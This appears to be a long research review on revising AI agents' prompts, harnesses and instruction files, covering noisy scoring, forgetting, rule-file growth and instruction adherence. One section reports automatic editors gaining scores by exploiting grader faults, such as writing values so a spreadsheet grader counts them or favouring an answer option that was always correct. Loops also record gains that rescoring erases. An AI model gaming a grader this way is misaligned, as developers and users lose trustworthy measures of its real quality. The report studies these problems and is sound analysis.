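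Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested this editor more strictly. They used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark. The editor learned from 45 tasks, the researchers chose its best harness using another 10, and they measured the result on the remaining 34. Across three models, the average score on those 34 tasks was 63.2% with both the original and the edited harness. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

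The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit. With 34 tasks, three models and two runs of each, the difference between the averages could have a standard error of nearly 5 points. Ten tasks are also very few for choosing the best harness, because one lucky success raises a score by 10 points. The editor had fewer rounds than in the original experiment, and saw only one attempt per task in each round. But the result shows that gains on the editor's own tasks are a poor guide to gains on other tasks.

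Wang and colleagues also asked whether editing was a good use of computation. The editor raised the average single-attempt success rate from 67.6% to 69.7% when it worked on all 89 tasks. The original harness reached 82.0% when it was given five attempts at each task and any attempt that passed the task's tests was kept. This alternative works only where a reliable test can identify the successful attempt, and a customer-support desk usually doesn't have such a test.

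Editing did much better in long games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games in which the agent has to work out the rules and the goal. Wang and colleagues compared an agent that could only revise its play with one that could also rewrite its harness as it went along. Rewriting the harness raised the average score on 25 games from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents wrote tools for comparing successive screens and tracking routes. On five strategy and simulation games from a second test, the gains were about 4 and 6 points.

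These experiments used each harness for only one game, so the scores do not show whether the changes would help in another. The games suit this kind of editing because their rules stay the same between attempts, so what an agent learns from one failure remains useful.

The number of results the editor reads before each change may also matter. In *SEAGym*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) had Lin and colleagues' editor go through 80 training tasks five times. They varied the number of tasks in each round and measured performance on 55 held-out tasks.

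| Tasks per round | Number of rounds | Held-out score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 38.2% → 23.6% |
| 20 | 20 | 40.0% → 49.1% |
| 40 | 10 | 41.8% → 43.6% |
| 80 | 5 | 41.8% → 25.5% |

Only the rounds of 20 tasks produced a sizeable gain. Zheng and colleagues suggest that with rounds of 10 the editor had too little evidence and too many chances to break something, while with rounds of 80 it had more transcripts than it could study properly. They ran each size once, and the gain at 20 was five tasks, so the best size could easily be different. The losses are easier to explain, because in both cases the editor had broken part of the code that runs the agent.

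Even the successful run came close to failing. After the fourth pass through the training tasks, the agent solved only 6 of the 80 because a change had damaged how the harness assembled its messages. The editor repaired this during the fifth pass, and the agent finished with 43 solved, up from 34 at the start. It had gained 13 tasks and lost 4 that it could originally solve.

### Which changes do the damage

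In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026) had two automatic editors, one of them Lin and colleagues', improve a coding agent on one type of task and then on another. On 50 bug-fixing tasks, Lin and colleagues' editor raised the agent's score from 82% to 96%. The editor then spent five rounds improving the agent at writing tests that reveal bugs, after which the agent could fix none of the original 50 bugs. The loss was smaller when the two types of task were more similar. When the second task was adding features to a program, the agent lost 29% of its bug-fixing score with one editor and 66% with the other.

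The researchers then examined the tasks the agent had once solved but now failed. They linked 87.1% of these losses to new checks on the agent's work, 8.2% to changes in its working procedure, and 0.6% to new rules about time limits. To measure the effects separately, they added one typical change of each kind to the best bug-fixing harness, which had scored 96%.

| Change added | Bug-fixing score | Average time per task |
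|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 246 seconds |
| Check on submitted work | 0% | 416 seconds |
| New working procedure | 66% | 822 seconds |
| Time-limit rules | 96% | 440 seconds |

The check rejected any submission that changed files other than tests. That suits an agent whose job is to write tests, but it makes fixing a bug impossible. The new procedure combined prompt instructions with code that blocked commands for downloading software and other material, so the 30-point drop it caused cannot be attributed to the prompt alone. An agent may use some judgement about whether a written reminder applies to its task, but it cannot ignore code that rejects its work.

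A condition on the check could have prevented the worst loss. In a preliminary experiment, one of the editors wrote a check that demanded test files only when the task was to write tests, but the check recognised those tasks by a stock phrase in their descriptions. When Zhao and colleagues removed the phrase from the descriptions, the editor stopped writing such conditions and applied its checks to every task.

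Additions can also do harm without contradicting anything. In *EVOHARNESSBENCH*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) gradually gave agents more tools, more written procedures or more specialist agents to delegate to. Performance on tasks from earlier stages fell by 12.1% with more tools, 13.8% with more procedures and 46.4% with more specialist agents, even though everything those tasks required was still available. With more options, the agents chose badly more often.

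Prompt changes contributed least to the gains in Lin and colleagues' experiment. When they transferred parts of the finished harness to the original harness one at a time, the new tools, the new long-term memory and the new code that runs between the agent's steps each raised the score, but the new prompt lowered it. The combined gain did not equal the sum of the separate gains. The researchers' editor was good at predicting which tasks a change would fix but, like the editor in the Telecom run, poor at predicting which ones it would break.

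## Automatic revision judged by noisy scores, over 1,030 runs

The Telecom agent's rise and fall happened in a single sequence of edits, and a second sequence from the same starting point might have ended differently. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured how much such sequences differ. They ran automatic editors 1,030 times, starting each run from an unrevised agent. A revision history is one complete run, from the unrevised agent to the final version.

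The seven editors in the study share a basic loop. A language model proposes a change, the agent attempts a set of validation tasks with the change, and the editor keeps the change if the score is higher. Four of the editors revise text that the agent reads, such as its prompt, its memory or a "skill" (a written procedure for a type of task). The other three revise the harness more broadly. On three of the four benchmarks, however, two of the text editors, Trace2Skill and ReasoningBank, kept every proposal without scoring it first.

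Zeng and colleagues think the language models in this loop write some good changes, but the loop stalls because the scores are too noisy to identify them. They call this the Resolution Hypothesis, where "resolution" means the smallest real improvement that the scores can reliably detect.

### Two reasons why scores differ

When an editor has finished, someone scores its final version once on a set of tasks. That score is

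score = Y + ε

where Y is the version's true success rate on those tasks and ε is evaluation noise. If someone repeated everything, including the revision, both parts would change, and

variance of the score = τ² + σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the evaluation noise, and τ² is the variance in true quality between revision histories. A team can estimate σ by scoring one finished version many times, but to estimate τ it must repeat the whole revision process from the start. A team that has patched one agent for a year has only one revision history, so it cannot estimate τ.

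Zeng and colleagues used six models and ran each editor at least eight times on each combination of model and benchmark they tested. They scored every final version 8 or 16 times on held-out tasks, which took more than two million attempts. The evaluation noise had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 4.5 percentage points, while the standard deviation between histories ranged from 0 to 12.3 points. When Lin and colleagues' editor revised a spreadsheet agent built on the small model GPT-5.4 nano, the true quality of the final versions had a standard deviation of about 12 points, and on average they were slightly worse than the unrevised agent.

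Differences of this size make it hard to tell which editor is better. In nine published papers on such editors, the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Zeng and colleagues calculated that detecting a lead of that size takes about 5 revision histories per editor on SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet editing, and 23 on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. Only six of the 171 published comparisons averaged over more than one history. With a single history each, the best of the four text editors would rank first on Terminal-Bench 33% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

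### Good changes exist

For the first test of the hypothesis, a language model wrote 100 skills after studying transcripts from 10 Terminal-Bench tasks. Zeng and colleagues then ran each skill 16 times on each of 10 other tasks. The skills' success rates averaged 49.2% and ranged from 41.9% to 57.5%.

The highest score among 100 skills is a poor estimate of that skill's quality. Each skill had 160 runs, so its score had a standard error of up to 4 points. If all 100 skills had been identical, the highest score could be expected to be as much as 10 points above the average by chance. The best skill's actual lead over the average was smaller than that.

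A second comparison allows for this. Zeng and colleagues estimated the success rate of the best skill for each task, and these rates averaged 61.8%. The same method gave 58.4% for 100 simulated skills of equal quality. The remaining 3.4 points are evidence that some skills really were better than others. This difference ranged from 2.2 points, which could have been luck, under the most cautious statistical setting they tried to 6.4 points under the least cautious. Achieving it also requires choosing a different skill for each task, which is not possible with one prompt for all tasks.

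The better skills in a second pool were ordinary. One of the two with the highest average told the agent to copy function names exactly as written in the task, because a hidden test might call the functions by those names.

### A single run hardly identifies them

The second pool also contained 100 skills, which Zeng and colleagues ran at least eight times on each of 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. They applied several selection methods to each skill's first run on a task and used the later runs to estimate how good the skills really were.

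Of two skills, the one that scored higher on its first run was the better skill 49.7% of the time, give or take 1.9 points. The two selection methods that used two runs did no better, at 48.6%. Of the skills that selection accepted as improvements on the unrevised agent, 62.1% were worse than it, compared with 30.5% of the whole pool. The 95% interval for the 62.1% figure runs from about 19% to 100%, so selection may have been better or worse than accepting skills at random.

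A result near 50% is less surprising than it sounds. Suppose two skills pass a task with probabilities p and q, where p is higher, and each skill gets one run. If a coin toss settles ties, the better skill wins with a probability of

1/2 + (p − q)/2

A skill that is really 10 points better therefore wins only 55% of the time.

The coin-toss result applies to comparisons on a single task. Editors normally add up results from many tasks, so they should do a little better. In the study's revision histories on Terminal-Bench, they used 18 validation tasks. Judging by the noise that Zeng and colleagues measured, the scores of two identical versions on 18 tasks would typically differ by about 9 points, and a version that is really 4 points better would score higher about two times out of three.

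Reading the whole transcript did not help. Zeng and colleagues had a language model judge each skill from the first run, without telling it whether the run had passed, and it picked the better skill 45% to 49% of the time. Models can judge single attempts to some extent, however. Wang and colleagues had models choose the best of their own five attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks without seeing any test results, which raised the average success rate from 68.2% to 72.3%. But even a correct verdict on one attempt is weak evidence about the skill, because the same skill might fail on the next attempt.

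The tests on these two pools used only Terminal-Bench tasks and one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Selection may work better on tasks where an agent's results vary less.

### Recorded gains and real gains

Zeng and colleagues next examined what the loop had achieved in practice, using eight revision histories for each pairing of a text editor (SkillOpt-Lite or GEPA) with one of two models. The editors had scored each version once per validation task, and the researchers rescored every version about eight times on the same tasks.

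By the end of the histories, the recorded gains averaged between 6.9 and 9.0 points, depending on the editor and model. On rescoring, the results were between a 3.2-point loss and a 0.4-point gain.

The histories also drifted apart. They all began with the same version, so the variance between them started at zero. By the last round, after subtracting evaluation noise, it was between 4.2 and 24.5 squared points, or a standard deviation of about 2 to 5 points.

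The 32 histories contained 119 versions in all, fewer than four each, and SkillOpt-Lite had only three rounds. That is too few to show whether the spread grows with the square root of the number of changes, as it does in a random walk. The spread appeared mostly on the validation tasks. On 53 held-out tasks, the standard deviation between histories was 1.5 points or less for these editors and models, except for GEPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, where it was 6.0.

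*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) found the same gap between recorded and real quality on other tasks. Small models rewrote their own one-sentence instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. When the loop reused the same 16 examples for every decision, the final recorded score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out examples. With 256 examples, the difference was 1 to 5 points. On the bank queries, the loop with 16 examples recorded a gain of 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, within the margin of error.

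Some recorded gains were real. On the question-sorting task, the smaller of two models improved by 13.7 points with 16 examples and by 24.2 with 256. A one-sentence instruction left a lot of room for improvement, and a change that large shows up even in a noisy score.

### How keeping lucky scores produces a random walk

Suppose an editor proposes four changes in each round. Their true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, and scoring adds noise with a standard deviation of 6 points, about what 18 Terminal-Bench tasks would give. Hu and Tang's model of selection then gives the following steps:

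1. The four scores vary because of both the true effects and the noise, with a standard deviation of √(2² + 6²), or 6.3 points. The highest is on average 6.5 points above the mean of the four.
2. Only a share of 2²/(2² + 6²), or one tenth, of that lead is real. The winning change is therefore about 0.65 points better than the average proposal, and the rest of its lead is luck.
3. The editor keeps the winner if it scores higher than the current version, and records the whole difference as progress. The luck disappears when someone scores the new version again, but the change stays in the prompt.
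4. The next round starts from the changed prompt and adds another change, again chosen almost at random.

The true effects of the accepted changes add up like those of the shop developer's patches. Each is roughly the average proposal's effect plus 0.65 points, give or take 2 points, so the random part of the total after n changes is about 2√n points. If the average proposal lowers the success rate by 0.65 points, selection offsets this loss and the success rate follows a random walk. If the average proposal lowers it by more, the success rate declines on average, even though the editor records a gain each time it accepts a change.

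*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares automatic revision judged by noisy scores to testing many hypotheses on one small dataset. It reports that 72% to 100% of accepted changes were false acceptances when no real gain was available.

### Differences from Rule 4

Under Rule 4, the marble's whole error becomes part of the funnel's next position. When a change to the prompt gets a lucky score, only the change is added to the prompt, not the error in its score, so each step is as large as the change's true effect. In the example, the steps are about 2 points however noisy the scoring is. Reducing the noise makes the steps more likely to go in the right direction, but not smaller.

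Rule 4 also has no tendency to move toward the target, whereas each proposed change is meant to improve the agent. Only 30.5% of the skills in the second pool were worse than the unrevised agent, so accepting one at random would probably have helped. Later changes are less likely to help. Hu and Tang found that 75% to 100% of first rewrites improved the agent on the question-sorting task. Across models and tasks, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites did. This fits the expectation that patches help most while an agent still has large fixed faults.

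Better selection can also raise the average. In the example, averaging 16 runs per validation task instead of using one would cut the noise from 6 points to 1.5. The winner would be about 1.65 points better than the average proposal, instead of 0.65. Zeng and colleagues tried this in 16 revision histories with SkillOpt-Lite. The average held-out score rose from 61.4% with single runs to 64.4%, and the best final version's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. They give no margin of error for these gains, and each decision required 16 times as many validation runs.

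In the histories with single runs, the random walk could also stop. An ordinary candidate sometimes got a very high score by luck, such as 80%, and became the version to beat. Later candidates, including better ones, could not match that score, and the revision stalled within four rounds. Hu and Tang call this "lock-in." It can block bad changes as well as good ones. The funnel experiment has no equivalent, because the funnel moves after every drop.

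Zeng and colleagues also looked for measures less noisy than pass or fail. One was the share of an agent's checks, such as tests after an edit, whose output would show the agent a failure if there were one. The variance of its evaluation noise was 13 to 57 times smaller than that of the pass-or-fail result. However, a less noisy measure is useful for selection only if it is related to success, and an agent that checks its work properly may not solve more tasks.

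The study covers only revisions to the text and code around a model whose weights stay fixed. It uses automatic editors instead of human developers, who may have reasons for a change that do not depend on a score. The results apply most directly to someone who tries a new wording, sees the score go up and keeps it.

### Memories that no one checks

Some agents write their own lessons after each task and read them before later ones. This comes closer to Rule 4, because the latest result becomes part of the next task's starting point without any comparison with the previous version. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two such systems, including ReasoningBank, on website tasks, running each three times from an empty memory.

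In 17 of 24 comparisons, scores varied more between these repetitions than between repetitions of an agent without memory. This is weaker evidence than 24 independent results would be, because three repetitions give only a rough estimate of spread and both systems shared the same comparison agents.

When the map website failed to load on tasks about travel distances, the agent estimated the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. The estimate was sometimes close enough to pass, and the agent saved the method as a lesson. The earlier this happened, the more often the agent used the formula on later tasks instead of the site's route planner.

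The order of the tasks mattered too. In the usual order of WebArena, one of the sets of website tasks, easier tasks tend to come first. ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points higher than the agent without memory in that order, which could be luck. In shuffled orders it scored 4.5 points lower. Under Rule 4, reordering the same errors changes the marble's path but not its final position, which is the sum of the errors. An agent's lessons do not simply add up, because early lessons affect how it handles later tasks and therefore what it learns from them.

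Some bad lessons came from missing information. The input to the program that wrote the lessons left out the fact that the agent could use only a browser, so the program kept recommending other software interfaces. Ye and colleagues added this fact to the input, along with the grading criteria and the errors from failed clicks. In one shuffled order, the score rose from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% scored by the agent without memory.

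### Large gains from faults in the grading

Noise hides small improvements, but several published revisions raised scores by 10 to 40 points, far more than noise could explain. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains on 12 benchmarks. They read the revised prompts, picked the one rule that seemed most responsible for each gain, and added only that rule to the original prompt. In the 27 cases where the full revision gained more than 3 points, the single rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

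Many of these rules raised scores because they suited a fault in the grading. When the researchers repaired the faults they found and rescored the same prompts, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna, in percent.

| Benchmark | Original prompt | Fully revised | Original plus one rule | Original, grading repaired | Revised, grading repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
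| SpreadsheetBench | 35.3 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 69.4 | 75.3 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 11.5 | 51.0 | 69.3 | 80.3 | 82.8 |
| OfficeQA (government documents) | 35.5 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 60.9 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 37.0 | 73.8 | 46.7 | 60.8 | 59.6 |
| HotpotQA (questions on several articles) | 51.2 | 57.9 | 63.8 | 83.8 | 89.2 |

The SpreadsheetBench grader read formula cells without calculating them, so every formula counted as an empty cell. The rule was to write the computed value instead. A person who opened the spreadsheet would have seen the formula's result, so most of the gain had no value outside the test. The rule could make the agent worse for its users, because more than half of the test's tasks were requests for a formula.

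In LiveMathematicianBench, some multiple-choice questions included an option stating that a stronger result could be proved. That option was correct in all 85 questions where it appeared. The revised prompt told the agent to prefer it, and the agent improved only on questions that included it. Stating the rule in a single sentence produced much less of this gain, because the models often did not follow it. The longer, revised prompt gave a reason for the rule and repeated it just before the final answer.

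The researchers chose each rule after reading the revised prompts, so the test shows that one rule could produce most of a gain, but it does not show that the other rules were useless. Some gains also remained after the repairs. On HotpotQA, the revised prompt did help the agent find more of the relevant articles.

The spreadsheet fault may also affect other studies. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) recorded 42 revision histories with 388 proposed changes, of which only 55 set a new best validation score. The largest and most consistent gains, 29 to 38 points on held-out tasks, were on SpreadsheetBench, where the skills dealt with formulas that left required cells empty. On the three benchmarks other than SpreadsheetBench and LiveMathematicianBench, the five selected revised skills changed held-out scores by −0.4 to +6.8 points. Manglik and colleagues'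 spreadsheet agent also had a problem with uncalculated formulas. If their test graded formulas the same way, part of the agent's large gain also came from adapting to the grading.

Repeated attempts did little to overcome this obstacle. With the original skill, GPT-5.5 solved 50.5% of the spreadsheet tasks on one attempt and 54.8% when Liu and colleagues counted a success on any of several attempts. With the revised skill, it solved 85.8% on one attempt. The low scores had a common cause, and removing it raised them enough for the improvement to be detectable despite the noise, although the fault was in the grading.

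The same process can find a real fault in the agent. In Zeng and colleagues' study, two of the harness editors raised two models' scores on the household simulation ALFWorld by 16 to 32 points, and the researchers found no fault in the grading. The original agent remembered only its last two steps. In one revision history, changing only that setting raised the score by 29 points.

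## How instruction files grew in 1,867 code repositories

Developers who maintain an agent's rules by hand tend to add more than they remove. For *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 99 people who write rules for AI coding tools. Of these, 78% gave correcting the AI's errors as a reason for changing their rules, more than gave any other reason. Nearly half said they build up their rule files by adding a rule when the AI makes a mistake.

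The survey did not cover how often developers make such corrections. Cai and colleagues also classified 504 rule changes in 83 open-source projects, and only 32 of them, or 6%, corrected an AI error. More than half of the 504 changes gave the AI background about the project or extended the rules to new parts of it. In 22 of the 32 corrections, the developer added a rule, typically a prohibition, instead of editing or deleting an existing one.

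### Tracking single instructions

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked individual instructions through the history of files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md in 1,867 public code repositories, which store every saved version of a project's files. A program split each version of a file into single instructions, leaving out headings, code and tables, and looked for each instruction in the next version, allowing for small changes in wording. It counted an unmatched instruction as removed if it was in the older version and as added if it was in the newer one. In a hand-checked sample, the program made no false matches and found 93% of the true ones. The study recorded 247,694 instruction lifetimes.

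Excluding large rewrites, the average commit to one of these files added 4.7 more instructions than it removed. The average number of instructions per file peaked at 226% above the first version, but the median growth was 19%, so a minority of files that multiplied in size must account for most of the average growth. The number of instructions rose in 64% of the repositories with more than one version and fell in 27%. The median file ended with 39 instructions, and a tenth of the files had about 131 or more.

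Rewrites, which Chakrabarti defines as commits that remove at least 75% of a file's instructions, accounted for 67.2% of all removals. The median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12, and 31% of rewrites left the file empty.

The files then started growing again. In the 52 files with at least ten commits on either side of their first rewrite, the number of instructions rose by 2.8% per commit before the rewrite and 4.8% per commit after it. But the files were much smaller after the rewrite, so the higher percentage represented fewer added instructions. The median file grew by about 21% of its pre-rewrite size in the ten commits before the rewrite, and by only about 12% of that size in the ten commits after.

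The data offer little support for either part of Chakrabarti's claim that prompts grow without bound until agents stop functioning. The average net gain of 4.7 instructions per commit, over 19,267 commits, adds up to about 90,000 instructions. Rewrites removed about 84,000, nearly offsetting that growth across the whole collection. In the titles of 1,018 rewrite commits, maintainers mentioned that the file was too long 5% of the time and never mentioned that it had stopped working.

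### Why adding a rule is easier than removing one

A developer usually adds a rule just after seeing the failure it is meant to prevent, but someone who reads it months later sees only the rule. Deleting it might bring the failure back, while the harm from keeping one unnecessary rule is too small to notice. Chakrabarti argues that files grow because maintainers forget the reasons for their rules, and found that fewer than 1% of the instructions included a reason.

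The removal records fit this explanation. Leaving rewrites aside, the chance that a commit removes an instruction that has already been in the file for *a* commits is about

0.072 × e^(−0.222a)

The chance that a commit deletes an instruction is 5.8% when the instruction is one commit old, and it halves about every three commits. Multiplying the chances of surviving each commit gives 0.745, so about three quarters of all instructions would stay until someone rewrote the file. A file that gained six instructions per commit would keep four or five of them. If the chance of deletion stayed at 5.8%, every instruction would eventually disappear, and the file would level off at about 17 commits' worth of additions.

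Older instructions were less likely to be deleted, whereas they would have been more likely to be deleted if instructions mainly became outdated. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, perhaps because they remembered the reasons for them better, or perhaps because they felt freer to delete them. Older instructions may instead survive because they are good and maintainers removed the bad ones early. Chakrabarti's model of this explanation fits the data much worse than the forgetting model under one estimation method, but only somewhat worse under another. Forgetting is a plausible cause of the pattern, but the repository histories cannot establish it.

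A maintainer who doesn't know why a rule was added would have to test whether it is still needed. Testing each rule separately can mislead. Suppose two rules both tell an agent to check the order number before issuing a refund. Removing either one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, but removing both brings back the failure. To be certain of finding the smallest prompt that works, the maintainer would have to test every combination of rules, and 39 rules have 2³⁹ combinations, or about 550 billion.

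A maintainer who wants a shorter prompt, but not necessarily the shortest, can more easily delete one rule at a time, test the agent after each deletion, and restore the rule if something breaks. This takes 39 tests and handles the duplicate refund rules correctly, because once the first is gone, deleting the second causes a visible failure. Noise is a harder problem because, as in the shop example, one rule's effect can be too small to detect without many thousands of runs. Tests can also reveal the value of a rule for a rare situation only if they include that situation.

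Moving the funnel back over the target undoes all the earlier bad adjustments at once, because the funnel keeps only its last position. But a developer who stops patching an instruction file still has all the old patches, and can't tell by looking which to remove.

A rewrite is the nearest equivalent to moving the funnel back, but it can also remove rules that the agent needs. Maintainers later added back some of the deleted instructions, and rewrites had removed 60% of the ones that returned. Since rewrites accounted for 67% of all removals, instructions removed in bulk were apparently no more likely to return than those deleted individually.

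### Recording the reason for a rule

Chakrabarti tested whether written reasons would keep prompts short, using tasks from IFEval, a benchmark whose requirements a program can check. A typical requirement is to write exactly three sentences or to use no commas. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Chakrabarti hid the requirements and gave a language model, the "maintainer," only a general description of the writing task.
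2. In each round, a second model wrote a response using the maintainer's prompt, and a program checked the response against two of the hidden requirements.
3. The maintainer received a vague complaint about any failure, for example that the response had the wrong number of sentences, and could add or delete instructions.
4. A new maintainer with no memory of earlier rounds took over for the next round.

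In one version of the experiment, the maintainer attached a note to each instruction. The note recorded the failure that had prompted the instruction, a guess at the hidden requirement, what would disprove the guess, and which guesses earlier maintainers had ruled out. Later maintainers could read the notes, but the model writing the responses could not.

Chakrabarti ran 184 tasks for 51 rounds each. The benchmark itself gave an average of 2.2 instructions per task, and excess size is how much larger the final prompt was than those instructions.

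| | Instructions at the end | Excess size | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic notes unrelated to the task | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
| Notes with reasons | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

The notes kept the prompts to an average of 2.2 instructions instead of 6.6, but the longer prompts met as many requirements, so this comparison gives no evidence that a longer prompt performs worse. Both met far fewer requirements than the benchmark's own instructions, which met 85.6%.

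The notes explained each rule, but they were also the only record of what earlier maintainers had tried, because every maintainer started without any memory. A human team has its own memory and the repository's history, so it would probably gain less from such notes. In a shorter test with 64 tasks, free-form notes left an excess of 84%, the same as no notes, while structured notes left the prompts slightly shorter than the benchmark's instructions.

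Notes may become more necessary as models improve. In a 15-round test without notes, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 ended with prompts 1.7 times as long as the benchmark's, while the much stronger Claude Opus 5 ended with prompts 6.7 times as long. Notes made Opus 5's prompts much shorter and raised the share of requirements met by about 8 percentage points, though the margin of error was nearly as large.

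*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a similar record for real projects. Each entry contains the rule, the situations it covers, the reason for it, the date, and the reviewer's comment that led to it. Developers add a rule only for a type of mistake that could happen again, not for a one-off typo. If the original failure is also recorded, someone can replay it later without the rule, as Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) did in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*.

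It is better to keep such records out of the agent's view. When Chakrabarti let the model writing the responses read the notes, the final prompts were longer by about 29% of the length of the benchmark's prompts and met no more requirements.

### Whether longer prompts work worse

Models follow a smaller share of their instructions when given very many at once. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews IFScale, a test in which 20 models wrote a business report that had to include up to 500 specified words. When all 500 were required, the best model included 68% of them.

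Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, found a decline with far fewer rules. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, such as a word limit, a fixed closing sentence, and lists of required and forbidden words. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 5 met every rule. With ten rules, it followed each one about 99.4% of the time, assuming failures were independent. The last column shows how often it would have met every rule if that rate had held as rules were added.

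| Rules | Met every rule | Expected at 99.4% per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 94% |
| 20 | 75% | 88% |
| 40 | 24% | 77% |
| 80 | 0% | 60% |

A model is less likely to meet every rule as the number of rules grows, even if it follows each one as reliably as before. The observed figures fell faster than this effect alone would explain, so the model also became less reliable on individual rules. But the change per rule was modest, since a 24% chance of meeting all 40 corresponds to following each one about 96.5% of the time.

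*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested instruction files in 1,650 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. The files included an instruction to begin every function (a named block of code) with a particular comment. McMillan varied the length of the main file, the position of the instruction, the number of files, and whether a second file contradicted the instruction.

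| What changed | Share of functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| File of 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Instruction at the top or bottom of the file | 67.7%, 61.8% |
| One, two or four files | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Without or with a contradicting instruction | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For length and contradiction, a further analysis favoured no effect by a factor of at least ten. For position and number of files, the experiment could not rule out effects of up to about 6 points.

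The two experiments measured different things. Eliav's rules all applied to the same short essay, so each one gave the model more to do. McMillan lengthened the files with ordinary project information, most of which required nothing extra when the agent wrote a function. A long prompt is therefore less of a problem if most of its rules concern situations that rarely arise together. The six reminders in the Telecom run were more like Eliav's rules, because they applied to the same conversations.

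McMillan's result on contradictions is also narrow. It shows only that the contradiction did not change which instruction the agent favoured. The first instruction required a comment in every function and the second file prohibited such comments, so every function violated one of the two. McMillan counted only violations of the first, so the experiment does not show that contradictions are harmless.

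Compliance varied more with the task. The agent included the comment in 84% of functions when it built a button and in 45% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. The odds of compliance also fell by about 6% with each further function in a session, though McMillan noticed this pattern only while analysing the data.

Rules in real projects may have little effect of either kind, because agents often do not follow them. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked agents' commits against their projects' instruction files and found that 37.3% of the rules it could check were never followed. Changing a rule seems to help for a while. In a sample of 160 rule changes, Cai and colleagues found that compliance averaged 49% over the five commits before a change, rose to 76% in the commit that made it, and fell to about 65% four or five commits later. Part of the initial rise may have occurred because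 developers were working on what the rule covered.

Chakrabarti's study includes a small test of shorter files on 37 real tasks from 11 repositories. An agent did the tasks with four versions of each instruction file, and two other models judged how well the agent followed the instructions that the maintainers had kept when they rewrote the file.

| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Kept instructions followed |
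|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111 | 42.1% |
| After the maintainers' rewrite | 27 | 37.5% |
| Shortened by a model without notes | 105 | 37.6% |
| Shortened by a model with notes | 92 | 44.2% |

The shortest files did not make the agent follow instructions any better, even though they contained little besides the instructions being judged. The comparison slightly favours the files from before the rewrite, because Chakrabarti left out tasks on which the agent had followed no instructions when using those files. Adding the notes, which a model had reconstructed from each project's history, made a clearer difference, raising the shortened files' score by 6.6 points.

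In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent completes its task, which matters more than whether it follows each rule. They gave Claude Code different sets of rules for 58 programming tasks that it solved only some of the time. It solved 50.0% without rules, and 63.8% both with carefully chosen rules and with rule files drawn at random from other people's projects. They suggest that the mere presence of rules makes the agent work more carefully.

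That improvement may be mostly luck. The 50.0% came from one run of each task, and all seven sets of rules beat that same low score. In a second experiment, which averaged three runs, the agent solved 60.3% of the same tasks without rules. It solved between 59% and 67% with 1 to 50 rules, and did best with 50. These tests could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more, so they rule out a large drop from 50 rules but not a drop of a few points.

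The effects of individual rules were just as hard to separate from chance. When Zhang and colleagues added 18 rules one at a time, 14 seemed to break at least two of 17 tasks that the agent had solved before. But the agent failed 12% of those tasks, or two of 17, when it repeated them without any rules. The researchers also removed each rule from the full set. The three rules whose removal lowered the score by more than 5 points were all prohibitions, and the four whose removal raised it by that much were all instructions to do something. Only the 20-point drop from removing the rule against refactoring unrelated code was statistically significant, and one such result among 18 tests could easily be due to chance.

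The rules in these experiments were mostly general advice that a capable model may follow anyway, such as handling edge cases or keeping changes small. Zhang and colleagues excluded project-specific facts, such as where a project stores a password, although these made up 65% of the 25,532 rules they collected. A patch that supplies a missing fact could matter far more than one that repeats general advice.

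## Two working records of agent failures and the rules written after them

A language model starts each session with no memory of the last, so an agent that a developer corrects in one session can make the same mistake in the next. Many developers therefore recommend writing each mistake down once, in a file that the agent reads at the start of every session.

### The case for recording every mistake

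The programmer Hashimoto (2026) calls this practice "harness engineering" in *My AI Adoption Journey*. Whenever an agent makes a mistake, he tries to build something that will prevent it for good. If the agent keeps running the wrong command, he adds a line to AGENTS.md. For other mistakes he writes a tool, such as a script that takes screenshots or runs selected tests. Every line in the instruction file for his project Ghostty came from a bad behaviour, and he reports that the file "almost completely resolved them all."

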